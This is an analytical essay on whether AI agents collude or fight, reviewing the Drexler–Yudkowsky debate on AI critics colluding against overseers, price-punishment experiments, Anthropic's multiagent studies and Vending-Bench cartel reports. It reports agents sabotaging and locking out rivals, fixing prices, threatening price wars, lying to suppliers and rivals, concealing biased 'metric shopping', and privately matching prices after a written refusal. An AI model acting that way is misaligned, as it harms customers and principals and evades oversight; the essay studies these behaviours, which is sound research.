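Suppose some systems propose solutions to an engineering problem and others look for faults. A plot to pass off a harmful design fails if one critic reports it, so for it to succeed, every critic has to take part. That gets harder as the critics become more numerous and varied, and harder still if they can't communicate freely, if each handles a problem once and keeps no memory of it, and if they don't know who else is involved. Drexler thinks good engineering would produce most of these conditions anyway, since anyone who wants reliable answers will want competing proposals and independent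 critics.

He is arguing against the view that highly capable systems will always collude, so he only has to show that they don't collude under some arrangements. He doesn't estimate how often they would collude without those arrangements.

When Drexler argued in 2022 that collusion among AI systems is fragile, Yudkowsky replied that it would not be fragile among sufficiently capable systems. Systems much smarter than people would look for a way around any obstacle people had set up, and they might not even need to communicate. Each could simulate the kinds of system the others might be, and cooperate if enough of those would cooperate in return. Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems might fail to do this, but doubted that they could protect anyone from the stronger ones that would soon follow.

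Drexler answered that systems can excel at engineering and planning without being general-purpose minds, and that people could use them to build defenses first. He also thinks greater capability could discourage collusion. A system capable of inferring that others exist would also infer that some of them are critics, built differently and assigned to expose it.

The disagreement is therefore about whether smarter agents would become better at predicting each other or mostly better at seeing the risks of a plot. Nobody can test this on superhuman systems yet. Yudkowsky's reply seems strongest for two systems that can study each other at length, and weakest for a large group whose members know little about one another.

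Nobody designs a market to meet Drexler's conditions. Two sellers that watch each other's prices every day are few, act repeatedly and see each other's moves, all of which he counts as helping collusion. They may even run the same model. But a single seller that undercuts the rest can break a price cartel, much as a single critic can expose a plot. Drexler's argument is therefore stronger evidence that people can prevent collusion than that collusion will be rare when nobody tries to prevent it.

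### Forcing an agent to cheat

To test whether existing agents would punish a price cut, Tran and Yu pause a simulated market and copy it, along with each agent's history and notes. In the copy, they lower one agent's price for a single round. Both versions then continue with the same random numbers, so any lasting difference should come from the cut. The two versions are matched imperfectly for models that run on OpenAI's servers, which adds noise.

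Suppose both firms charge 1.81, and the researchers lower one firm's price to 1.63 in the copy. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next round in the copy but still 1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut, a response of 1 per unit. A firm that maximizes only its current profit would also lower its price, but in this market by about 0.4 per unit of the cut, or 0.07 in the example. Tran and Yu therefore look for a response larger than that, and for evidence that the cut is unprofitable.

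They also ran agents that couldn't be colluding, such as models told to care only about the current round. Qwen3-32B responded to price cuts by lowering its own price more than a profit-maximizer would, but so did a version of it with no stake in the future, so they didn't count it as a punisher. They also multiplied every amount of money by ten. Equilibrium prices should then rise tenfold, with or without collusion, and an agent whose prices don't is probably following a fixed rule. To confirm that the test would detect punishment, they told a model to punish price cuts, and its response was 1.72 per unit of price cut.

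The table shows results for several kinds of pricing agent. Profit gain is defined as in Calvano and colleagues, where 0 is competitive and 1 is monopoly. The forced price cut was 10 percent, except for the Q-learning programs, which made whatever cut was most profitable for one round.

| Pricing agents | Profit gain | Rival's response per unit of cut | Did the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning programs | 0.86 | 1.30 | No |
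| Small model trained against itself | 0.10 | 0.00 | No |
| Small model trained against a rival that copies its last price | 0.96 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Small model trained against a rival that cheats (first of nine runs) | 0.96 | 1.00 | No |
| GPT-5.2, prompted but not trained further | 0.27 | 1.01 | Unclear |

The Q-learning programs punished price cuts with cuts of their own, as Calvano and colleagues had found. But when Tran and Yu forced one program to raise its price, its rival responded with a cut too. The programs seem to react to any departure from the pattern they have learned, which is cruder than punishing only the price cuts that undermine collusion.

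In a simulated asset market, Q-learning programs appeared to collude but did not punish each other for deviating. Informed traders in this market move the price against themselves when they trade heavily, so a cartel would trade less than competitors do. The programs went 86 percent of the way from the competitive amount of trading to the cartel amount. Yet a program that increased its trading made more profit, and its rival never reacted. Programs that gave no weight to future profits traded even less, so the threat of punishment can't be the explanation. Random price swings had made some heavy orders look unprofitable, and the programs stopped placing them too soon.

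### What small language models learned

The small model in the table is Qwen3-0.6B. Before training, it charged far more than a monopolist would, earned 13 percent of competitive profits, and did not respond to its rival. Tran and Yu trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes a choice more likely when it earns more than the other choices the model tried.

Trained against copies of itself, the model learned to charge its cost plus 0.50, close to the competitive markup of 0.47. It did this for all but 2 of 8,000 prices, regardless of what its rival charged. When the researchers multiplied the currency by ten, it still added 0.50, although the competitive markup was now 4.73. The model had not learned how to compete, only to add a fixed amount that was near the competitive markup in the original currency.

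The model first competed against a program that copied its last price, and it learned that undercutting was unprofitable and kept its prices high. Tran and Yu then paired the model with a copy of itself. Both copies charged twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times competitive profits, but neither responded to a price cut. Either could have earned more by cutting its price 10 percent, but each had learned to set prices as if the other would retaliate.

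The third training partner charged the monopoly price but undercut it by 10 to 25 percent in about half the rounds. The model could have stopped the undercutting for ten rounds at a time by starting a price war, which required charging less than both the competitive price and the partner's reduced price, but it never learned to do this. It learned to match the cuts instead, because matching was immediately profitable and the partner soon returned to the high price. When paired with a copy of itself, the model again charged twice its cost, but now each copy followed the other's cuts. This made a 10 percent cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs, though only narrowly in two of them. Cuts of up to 5 percent were still profitable.

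Prices and profits were almost identical whether the model had learned to avoid punishment or to match price cuts. Only the forced price cuts showed that just one of the two pairs would defend its high prices.

These results also count against the prediction that rivals will escalate. Early in an episode, answering a cheat with a price war would have earned the model about one round's competitive profit more than matching. But the model tried this only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a cheat, too rarely for training to reinforce it. When the researchers forced a price war in one response out of ten and trained the model on the result, it learned to start price wars, though in three of four runs it did so mostly in situations like the forced ones. Price wars did occur in two of the nine original runs, where copies of the model undercut each other until prices fell to cost or below.

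### Models that received only a prompt

Tran and Yu also tested nine language models in pricing without training them further, and only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut. It matched a 10 percent cut in full, whereas a firm maximizing its current profit would have matched about 37 percent of it. But only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and its average profit wasn't clearly above the competitive level. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses. Other models mentioned them in up to 16 percent of theirs but never retaliated, so mentioning price wars is weak evidence that an agent would start one.

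In the asset market, none of the models punished rivals unless instructed to, and they earned no more than competitive profits. Many of them traded almost the same amount regardless of market size, so the same pair could look fiercely competitive in one market and collusive in another. GPT-5.5 came much closer to the textbook prediction. In the larger market, it traded almost exactly the competitive amount against either one or two rivals.

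This is the best support so far for the view that most rivalry stays ordinary competition, but it has gaps. The models that Tran and Yu trained have 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems are thought to have, and a larger model might try the price war more often. The researchers tested no leading models from companies other than OpenAI and no agents with tools. The test lasts one round, so it can miss an agent that punishes only large or repeated cuts. The sample is also small, and a result of four runs out of nine is consistent with a true share anywhere from 14 to 79 percent.

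GPT-5.2's result also counts against the sceptic's view. Of the models tested in pricing, it was the only one that punished, and the only one both run through OpenAI's service and set to high reasoning effort. Reasoning effort alone can't explain the punishment, since an open model with the same setting didn't punish, but the result gives little reason to expect stronger models to punish less.

The method also requires a market that can be copied along with its agents. A regulator can't copy a live shop this way. It would have to run the firms' agents in a replica of the market, or compare price cuts across similar markets, which would give less precise answers.

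### High prices without threats

A lack of punishment between sellers doesn't show that their prices are competitive. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), by Natalie Collina, Eshwar Arunachaleswaran, Aaron Roth and two colleagues, proves that two sellers can settle on high prices even when neither threatens the other.

The proof concerns programs with no regret, meaning that over many rounds no single fixed price would have earned noticeably more. A stricter standard, no swap regret, also rules out any gain from replacing every use of one price with another. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* reports that Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, and two students showed that prices become competitive when both sellers meet the stricter standard. Collina and Arunachaleswaran asked what happens when only one seller meets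 it.

The two-seller market described earlier, with a unit cost of 10 and 100 customers who will pay up to 20, can illustrate the answer. Seller A uses a no-swap-regret program. Seller B ignores A and draws its price at random each round. It charges 20 in about 37 percent of rounds and otherwise something between 13.68 and 20, with the odds set so that its chance of charging more than *p* is 3.68/(*p* − 10). If A charges *p*, it sells to all 100 customers whenever B charges more, so its expected profit is

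100 × (*p* − 10) × 3.68/(*p* − 10) = 368.

A expects the same profit at every price in the range, so a slight change in B's odds is enough to make a price just under 20 the best choice for A. A's program will find that price. A then makes the sales when B charges 20, and B makes them in every other round, at the lower price it has drawn. B's expected profit is also about 368. Together the sellers take 736 of the 1,000 at stake, leaving customers 264 instead of the 1,000 they would have kept if both sellers had charged 10.

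Neither seller gains by switching programs. A is already making its best reply to B's odds, and B has chosen the most profitable odds against a rival that learns in this way. B isn't threatening A, because it keeps the same odds whatever A does. B doesn't have to get the odds exactly right, either. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, monopoly-like prices arise if one seller uses any no-regret program and the other earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random.

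Researchers disagree about whether to call this collusion. The paper suggests the definition may need to expand to cover it. Hartline told Quanta Magazine that "collusion is a two-way thing", which a single player must be able to refuse. If collusion requires punishment, the sellers' outcome only looks collusive.

High prices harm customers whether or not the agents enforce them. In Tran and Yu's pricing tests, six open models given the researchers' own prompt charged average prices from about 1.59 to 2.39, above the competitive price of 1.47, even though none of them punished price cuts. Agents may rarely run cartels, as the sceptic argues, but that doesn't make outsiders safe.

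Enforcement does affect how long high prices are likely to last. When nobody punishes a firm for cutting its price, it may keep the extra profit, and its rivals may have to follow. That could undo high prices caused by a model misreading its market, but it wouldn't undo those in the example with A and B, where neither seller would gain by changing its program.

### A market where the agents traded

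Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents for different principals mostly just traded. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then got an agent with a $100 budget. The agents posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging system without checking back with the employees. In the version of the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods. People who rated the deals put them close to the middle of a scale from unfair to one side to unfair to the other.

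Anthropic ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person's agent either Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike went for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

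The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice, and gave their deals almost exactly the same fairness ratings as Opus users did. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Ordinary competition can therefore have losers too, though here the losers were principals rather than outsiders. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave those instructions.

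The setting made peaceful trade likely. Buyers and sellers both gain from a deal, the items were mostly one-off belongings, and the principals were colleagues who would meet to hand them over. Sellers of items such as used snowboards had little to gain from forming a cartel, and the stakes were too low to give anyone much reason to fight. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and expects that agents working for corporations might face very different incentives.

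## Experiments in which the same models both colluded and fought

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents had more reason to collude or fight than in Project Deal. Sellers of the same product agreed to keep prices up, and programming agents with incompatible instructions sabotaged each other. In a simulated vending-machine market run by a company other than Anthropic, agents formed cartels and then broke them.

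### A pricing game with up to eight sellers

Anthropic's pricing game resembles the two-seller market described earlier, but has three to eight agents. Each pays the same wholesale price of 10 and tries to maximize its own profit.

When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In round 1, one agent told the others that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. Dividing a market that way gives each seller its own customers, so none of them has to undercut the others. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

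The researchers then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see a public board of listed prices, and they matched each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but identical prices don't establish it, since competing sellers of identical goods also end up charging the same price. Prices well above 10 or a response to undercutting would be better evidence, but the write-up reports neither. It also doesn't name the model or give the number of runs.

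The price floors are more convincing, and the number of sellers makes them more surprising. Both Calvano and colleagues' programs and human sellers in early laboratory studies colluded less successfully as their numbers grew. None of those sellers made explicit agreements, so the private channel may have made a larger cartel manageable.

Another explanation Anthropic offers is that agents running on the same model tend to act alike. In a separate experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started a software project at the same moment gave their branch of the code the same name. Identical sellers might settle on one price simply because they reason the same way. The researchers expect agents in real markets to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude.

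Acting alike can also ruin cooperation. The researchers had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. Although the agents could communicate, they settled on the same strategy, defected at the same time and lowered their own rewards. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They flooded it with automated requests, in one run sending 2.4 million to get 117 jobs accepted. This is similar to the waste in a contest over a prize, because each agent's extra requests mostly cancel out the others'.

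### Three agents and one codebase

The codebase experiment grew out of behavior that Anthropic had seen in real use. The researchers separately told three copies of the same model to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language. At first, no agent knew that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers ran the experiment 120 times for each model.

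Every model quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents interfered with each other's programs, cut off each other's access and disguised their own work as somebody else's. They grew more aggressive as the conflict went on.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs, or about 118 of 120. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens of each model's runs were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

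The unresolved runs come closest to escalation as defined here. The agents couldn't split the prize because only one language could win, but even drawing lots would have given each a one-in-three chance of finishing its task. In a stalemate, none of them finished and the software remained in dispute.

Mythos 5 was less peaceful than its 98 percent suggests. In some of those runs, one agent first won by locking the others out and only later reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce, so the others depended on its decision to relent. Mythos Preview, a related model, considered a lockout in its reasoning and called it "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that against an endless conflict that would leave the software unusable. An agent can therefore use force to end a fight. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out plans aren't necessarily better at coordinating,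 and can take forceful actions more quickly.

Many truces began when the agents realized that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They left notes apologizing, removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. This fits Fearon's argument that private information causes fights, although he focused mainly on rivals' strength, and these agents had been missing information about what their rivals wanted.

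In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to award a prize they couldn't divide, testing which language made the software perform best. The agent assigned to Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favor Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping." Rust won, and the other two agents handed over the code, though nothing forced them to accept the result.

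The tournament prevented a longer fight, but two of the three agents gave up on their instructions under a deal they had negotiated themselves. Principals from rival firms would probably object to that. Peace was also easier in this setting than it would be between such firms, because the agents could treat each other as colleagues and ask a human to decide, while agents working for competing companies have no shared boss to ask.

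### Cartels among vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, has produced a longer record. Its *Vending-Bench 2* describes a solo test in which an agent gets $500 and a simulated vending machine and is scored on its bank balance after a simulated year. The agent has to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and answer complaints. In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each has its own score. The models usually come from different developers, so they resemble agents of rival principals more closely than three copies of Claude do.

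Opus 4.6, one of the models that fought hardest over the codebase, organized a cartel in the Arena in early 2026. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and the agent congratulated itself: "My pricing coordination worked!" While coordinating with other sellers on price, the agent also raised their costs by steering them to expensive suppliers, which it denied months later, and by selling chocolate bars at a steep markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

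Accounts differ on the cartel's size. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a deal on water with one rival, while Claude World, a fan site, says all three rivals joined. Inc. quotes an email in which Opus 4.6 told one rival about its coordination with GPT-5.2, so Opus was dealing with at least two.

Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier Claude models, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). After one such agreement, it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly." It often threatened a price war against agents that undercut the agreed price, and warned one of them that Opus 4.8 and another seller had deeper reserves and that the offender "would bleed out first."

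These threats are closer to collusion in the strict sense than high prices are, because the agent was trying to hold its rivals to a deal. But Tran and Yu's tests showed that an agent that writes about price wars may never start one. Not every high price in the Arena came from a deal, either. Opus 4.8 also charged far more for Coke than its competitors, kept the price up after sales stopped, and wrote about "premium positioning".

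Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five Arena games among Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 finished last, so starting a cartel didn't guarantee success.

In the company's separate business simulations, which provided more runs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With only 12 runs per model, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to form cartels. Fable 5 had more opportunities to collude because it sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents. But the share of its emails that dealt with coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

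Counting agreements can miss some of the coordination. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes a case where Fable 5 refused in writing to join a cartel but reasoned privately that matching the rivals' higher prices "would likely maximize profit for everyone." Someone reading only the emails would have recorded a refusal, even though customers would have paid about the same as if it had accepted.

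### Agreements that broke

In July 2026 the Arena's competitors were Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They knew that their rivals were AIs but not which models. Inc. Russia reports that the first cartel began when Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for bottled drinks that cost the sellers $1.50 each. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it also charged $2.14. Sol then complained to the simulation's management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified, although Sol had broken the agreement first.

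The incentive is the same as in the two-seller market. Because customers almost always buy the cheapest option, Sol could give up one cent of a 65-cent margin and take its rival's water sales. Sol also tried to get management, an outside authority, to enforce a cartel, but management accepted complaints and never acted on them. Opus 5's response may have been punishment, but any seller that had just lost all its sales would have wanted to cut its price.

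Over six games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its competitors, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 had made many agreements, since it proposed or joined cartels in all six games. It agreed to price floors while planning to go below them on the most profitable products. It also began selling stock wholesale and offered rivals a discount if they kept their retail prices where it wanted them. It threatened a price war if they refused.

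A broken agreement didn't necessarily restore competitive prices. When the cartel failed in the first exchange between Sol and Opus 5, customers saved one cent a bottle, and the price was still 64 cents above cost. Repeated undercutting could close much of that gap, and in the earlier Arena games Fable 5 had complained that "penny wars" were squeezing it and a rival. But the 11 broken agreements show how unreliable Opus 5 was as a partner, and are little evidence of how much customers gained.

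A Harvard Business School study by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung, conducted with Andon Labs, found a similar sequence. The study tested 20 models, some alone and some in markets of four agents that could email each other, according to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*. The instructions neither told the agents to break rules nor forbade it. Three agents formed a cartel and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate. The cartel collapsed when one member found another undercutting the agreed prices and called this a "declaration of war."

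Soltes argues that the agents' misconduct was deliberate, because in their reasoning logs they chose it to raise profits. The study was still under peer review when he said so. It also used the same kind of simulated vending business as the Arena, so its results may share the Arena's quirks.

### Did the cartels pay?

Two trade publications make the July cartels look more profitable than they were. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both report that Opus 5 earned $11,182 against its rivals. Andon Labs' leaderboard lists that figure as Opus 5's average in the solo test. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 finished second in the Arena with about $7,000, behind Sol (about $7,400) and ahead of Kimi K3 (about $3,200).

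The winner broke far fewer agreements than the agent that colluded and cheated most, but the wrong figure makes them look like the same agent. Sol also paid customers more in refunds, $655 over the six games compared with Opus 5's $8.54.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of the three models colluded in the next round, which consisted of four games from September. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

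Comparing each model's Arena balance with its solo balance shows roughly how much money it lost to competition. In July, with cartels, Opus 5 made about 63 percent as much in the Arena as alone, and GPT-5.6 Sol made about 77 percent as much. In September, without cartels, the three models made between 73 and 88 percent as much. If the July cartels had worked well, the July figures should probably have been higher than the September ones. But the models differed between rounds, and a weak rival can raise everyone else's sales, so the comparison doesn't show that collusion lost money.

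The three agents in the September experiment competed on price, but all of them deceived suppliers, and Grok 4.7 also lied to rivals. Outsiders can therefore lose money to agents that haven't formed a cartel.

### What differed between the settings

Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each took part in Arena cartels and fought over the codebase, so something about the settings must have influenced what they did. The settings differed in several ways.

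| | Pricing game | Codebase | Vending-Bench Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can agents divide the prize? | Yes, as profit | No, only one language can win | Yes, as profit |
| Do they know their rivals' aims? | Probably, since all have the same task and costs | Not at first | Mostly, though not which model each rival is |
| Can they communicate? | Through a private channel, or only through listed prices | Mainly by leaving notes in shared files | By email |
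| What enforces a deal? | Only the agents' own prices | Lockouts, or an appeal to a human | Threats of a price war; management never acts |
| Are there outsiders to charge? | Yes, simulated buyers | No | Yes, simulated customers |
| What happened? | Price floors or matched prices | Sabotage, then force, surrender, truce or stalemate | Cartels in several rounds, many of them broken; none in September |

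The table fits the cases for collusion and escalation fairly well. Agents colluded where they could divide profits and had customers to charge, and they fought where only one could win and no outsider could pay for a settlement. But the pricing game and the codebase differ on all of these points, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

For instance, the codebase agents may have fought because they couldn't divide the prize, or because they mistook each other for saboteurs. The truces are evidence for the second explanation. The prize was no easier to divide at the end of a run than at the beginning, yet nearly all of Mythos 5's runs ended in agreement. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 usually didn't reach agreement in the same setting, which Anthropic attributes to their failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

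The model matters as well as the setting. Opus 5 joined cartels in all of its Arena games, while its successor joined none two months later. Training may explain the difference, but the two models also faced different rivals, and a cartel needs at least two willing sellers.

The agents may also have believed different things about the stakes. Mythos Preview worried about harming real colleagues, whereas Opus 4.8 reasoned that "price coordination via messaging is allowed in this sim", and Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because the customers were simulated anyway. Agents that would fix prices in a game might refuse to do so in a real shop. According to Inc. Russia, the Arena's researchers acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation and that the evidence was closer to a set of observations than a firm basis for ranking models. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs,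 still doesn't dismiss the results, arguing that nobody has yet shown that current models can tell a game from real life, as people usually can.

A controlled test would change one row of the table at a time. Researchers could rerun the codebase experiment but tell the agents each other's instructions at the start, or ask for three separate programs, one in each language. If the sabotage stopped in only one of those versions, that would identify the cause much better than a comparison with vending machines can. Anthropic did something similar in the pricing game when it removed the agents' private channel, and the agents kept matching prices.

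## Does repeated interaction bring peace or raise the stakes?

The sellers in the pricing game and the Arena met repeatedly. Economists usually expect repetition to help rivals cooperate, because each can punish the other's cheating in later rounds. But a long future also gives rivals more to fight over if winning now makes one of them stronger later.

### How patient rivals have to be

The folk theorem is a family of results about games that the same players play repeatedly. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1996) explains that these results typically show that almost any outcome can be an equilibrium when the players care enough about the future. Roughly, an outcome can last if every player does better under it than they would if the others punished them as harshly as possible. Two patient sellers could therefore keep charging the monopoly price, the competitive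 price or almost anything in between, so the theorem shows that collusion is possible but doesn't predict it.

How much the future has to matter depends on the punishment. With a discount factor of δ, an income of 500 in every round, starting now, is worth 500 + 500δ + 500δ² + … = 500/(1 − δ). Suppose the two sellers in the market example both charge 20, and any undercutting makes them both charge 10 for good. A seller that undercuts very slightly earns almost 1,000 this round and nothing afterwards. The cartel holds if

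500/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,000, or δ ≥ 1/2.

In the contest example, two agents that spend nothing each net 500. An agent that breaks the truce with a tiny outlay also gets almost 1,000, but then both go back to spending 250 a round and netting 250. The truce holds if

500/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,000 + 250δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 2/3.

Cheating is equally tempting in both cases, but sustaining the truce takes more patience because the agents lose less when it breaks down. A harsher punishment would reduce the patience required. An agent could prevent its rival from netting more than 0 by spending 1,000 a round, but the punisher would also net 0, so it would need a reason to carry out the threat.

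The discount factor can also include the chance that the rivalry ends. If the agents value next month as much as this one, but there is a one in three chance each month that they never meet again, δ is 2/3. A round lasts as long as a rival takes to notice a move and respond. For programs that change prices every hour, δ is close to 1, so two of them should easily pass these thresholds. Larger groups need a higher δ. Sellers that can't see each other's prices may also mistake a slump in demand for cheating and start a price war.

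Calvano and colleagues' programs behaved roughly as this reasoning suggests, colluding much less when δ was low. Fish and colleagues' language models barely changed their prices when told to prefer early profit, so it is less clear that such a threshold applies to them.

### A known last round

Cooperation can also fail because both sides know when their interaction will end. Suppose the two sellers know they will meet exactly ten times. In round 10, neither has future cooperation to protect, so both undercut. Since they will undercut in round 10 whatever happens in round 9, they have nothing to lose by undercutting in round 9 either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the sellers undercut in all ten and do no better per round than if they had met only once.

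*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) gives this result little practical weight because small changes to the game can undo it. For example, it may not hold if some players don't know when the last round is. Few businesses know exactly when they will stop competing, though agents bidding for a fixed series of contracts might.

### When winning lasts

The market and contest examples assume that a rival comes back at full strength after every round. In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) model a conflict in which waste rises when rivals value the future more, when resources can grow faster, and when fighting is more effective. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) explain why in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*: rivals that settle share what is available today but give up the chance to win a permanent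 advantage.

Suppose two agents share an income of 1,000 a round. Neither trusts the other to disarm, so each spends 100 of its 500 on arms and keeps 400. Here "arms" could mean lawyers or lobbyists as well as weapons. If either agent attacks, the fight destroys one round's income. Each has an even chance of winning, and the winner gets 1,000 a round from then on and no longer needs arms. The loser gets nothing. Peace is worth 400/(1 − δ) to each agent and fighting is worth 0.5 × 1,000 × δ/(1 − δ), so fighting pays when

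500δ > 400, or δ > 0.8.

| δ | Value of peace to each agent | Value of fighting to each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 800 | 500 |
| 0.8 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.95 | 8,000 | 9,500 |

Both sides can gain from fighting because it costs the pair 1,000 once, while an armed peace costs them 200 in every round. When δ is above 0.8, the total cost of arms exceeds the cost of the fight. Dividing the income differently won't help, because at that point the pair gets less in total from peace than from fighting. If they could make a binding agreement to disarm, each would keep 500 a round and they would never gain from fighting. This is an example of the commitment problem that Fearon described in 1995.

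The 0.8 threshold depends on the model's assumptions. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) uses a similar model in which the agents must also pay for arms in the round when they fight. That would raise the threshold here to about 0.83. If the fight destroyed three rounds' income instead of one, the threshold would be about 0.93.

*The Costs of Conflict* criticizes models of this kind for assuming that a fight destroys the same amount however heavily the rivals have armed. If heavier arming makes fights more destructive, the example may overstate how readily patient agents would attack. But a longer future can also lead agents to spend more on arms. In a version of McBride and Skaperdas's model where agents choose their own arms spending and a fight destroys half a round's income, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles what each side spends,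 so they give up more income to arms even when they stay at peace.

### The same future, opposite effects

McBride and Skaperdas tested their model on 72 people at a university laboratory. In each match, two people chose once between splitting an income of 100 points a round and flipping a coin for all of it. If they split it, each paid a fee of 30 a round and kept 20. If either chose to flip, they paid the same fees in the first round and lost another 30 to damage, but after that the winner collected 100 a round without fees. The researchers varied the chance that the match would continue after each round.

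| Chance of another round | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from flipping | How often people chose to flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% |

People chose to flip much more often when the prize would last. The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance, which isn't surprising, because flipping was the better bet in both. Each person chose only once per match, so nobody could punish a rival for flipping. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to a lasting prize, but it doesn't show how strongly fear of punishment might have held them back.

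McBride and Skaperdas took their continuation probabilities from an earlier experiment on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* describes that experiment, in which the game was the same in every round and players could respond to what a partner had done. The prospect of more rounds significantly reduced opportunistic behavior. So the same chance of meeting again can make people more cooperative in one game and more aggressive in another.

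What decides between these effects is whether gains compound into power over the rival. Suppose that in the market example, a seller that loses all its customers for one round has a probability *q* of going out of business. The survivor can then charge everyone 20 for good. If the undercut seller survives, both charge 10 from then on, as before. The cartel now holds only if

δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − *q*)).

When *q* is 0, this gives the old threshold of 1/2. When *q* is 0.4, the sellers need a δ of at least 0.83. Once *q* reaches 0.5, no amount of patience is enough, because a seller that undercuts is too likely to escape retaliation.

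An agent that undercuts a rival on bottled water usually gains little beyond some sales, but a lawsuit can have more lasting effects. McBride and Skaperdas argue that winning in court strengthens a firm's position in later disputes, while settling may encourage others to sue. A firm's agent might therefore refuse a settlement that would look generous if only the current case mattered.

### Easier to enforce, harder to agree

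Even if neither side can win for good, a long future can delay cooperation. Rivals must first agree on a deal, and each will prefer terms that favor it. In the first stage of Fearon's 1998 model, two states hold out for different deals, and both suffer from having no agreement until one gives in. In the second, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a state caught breaking the deal permanently loses the other's cooperation.

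Patience helps in the second stage, because more deals become enforceable as the states give more weight to the future. But it also makes them bargain harder in the first stage, because better terms are worth more if they will last, and a side that values next year almost as much as this one loses less by waiting. As the states' discount rate approaches zero, the expected delay before they reach a deal grows without limit.

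Fearon gives an example in which getting the better terms is worth 20 percent more than getting the worse ones, and both states discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they reach agreement within a year about 63 percent of the time. By the same formula, that would fall to about 39 percent if they discounted the future by only 5 percent a year. Neither side can expect to do better in that equilibrium than if it had accepted the worse terms at the start, because the expected loss from delay cancels out the expected gain from winning.

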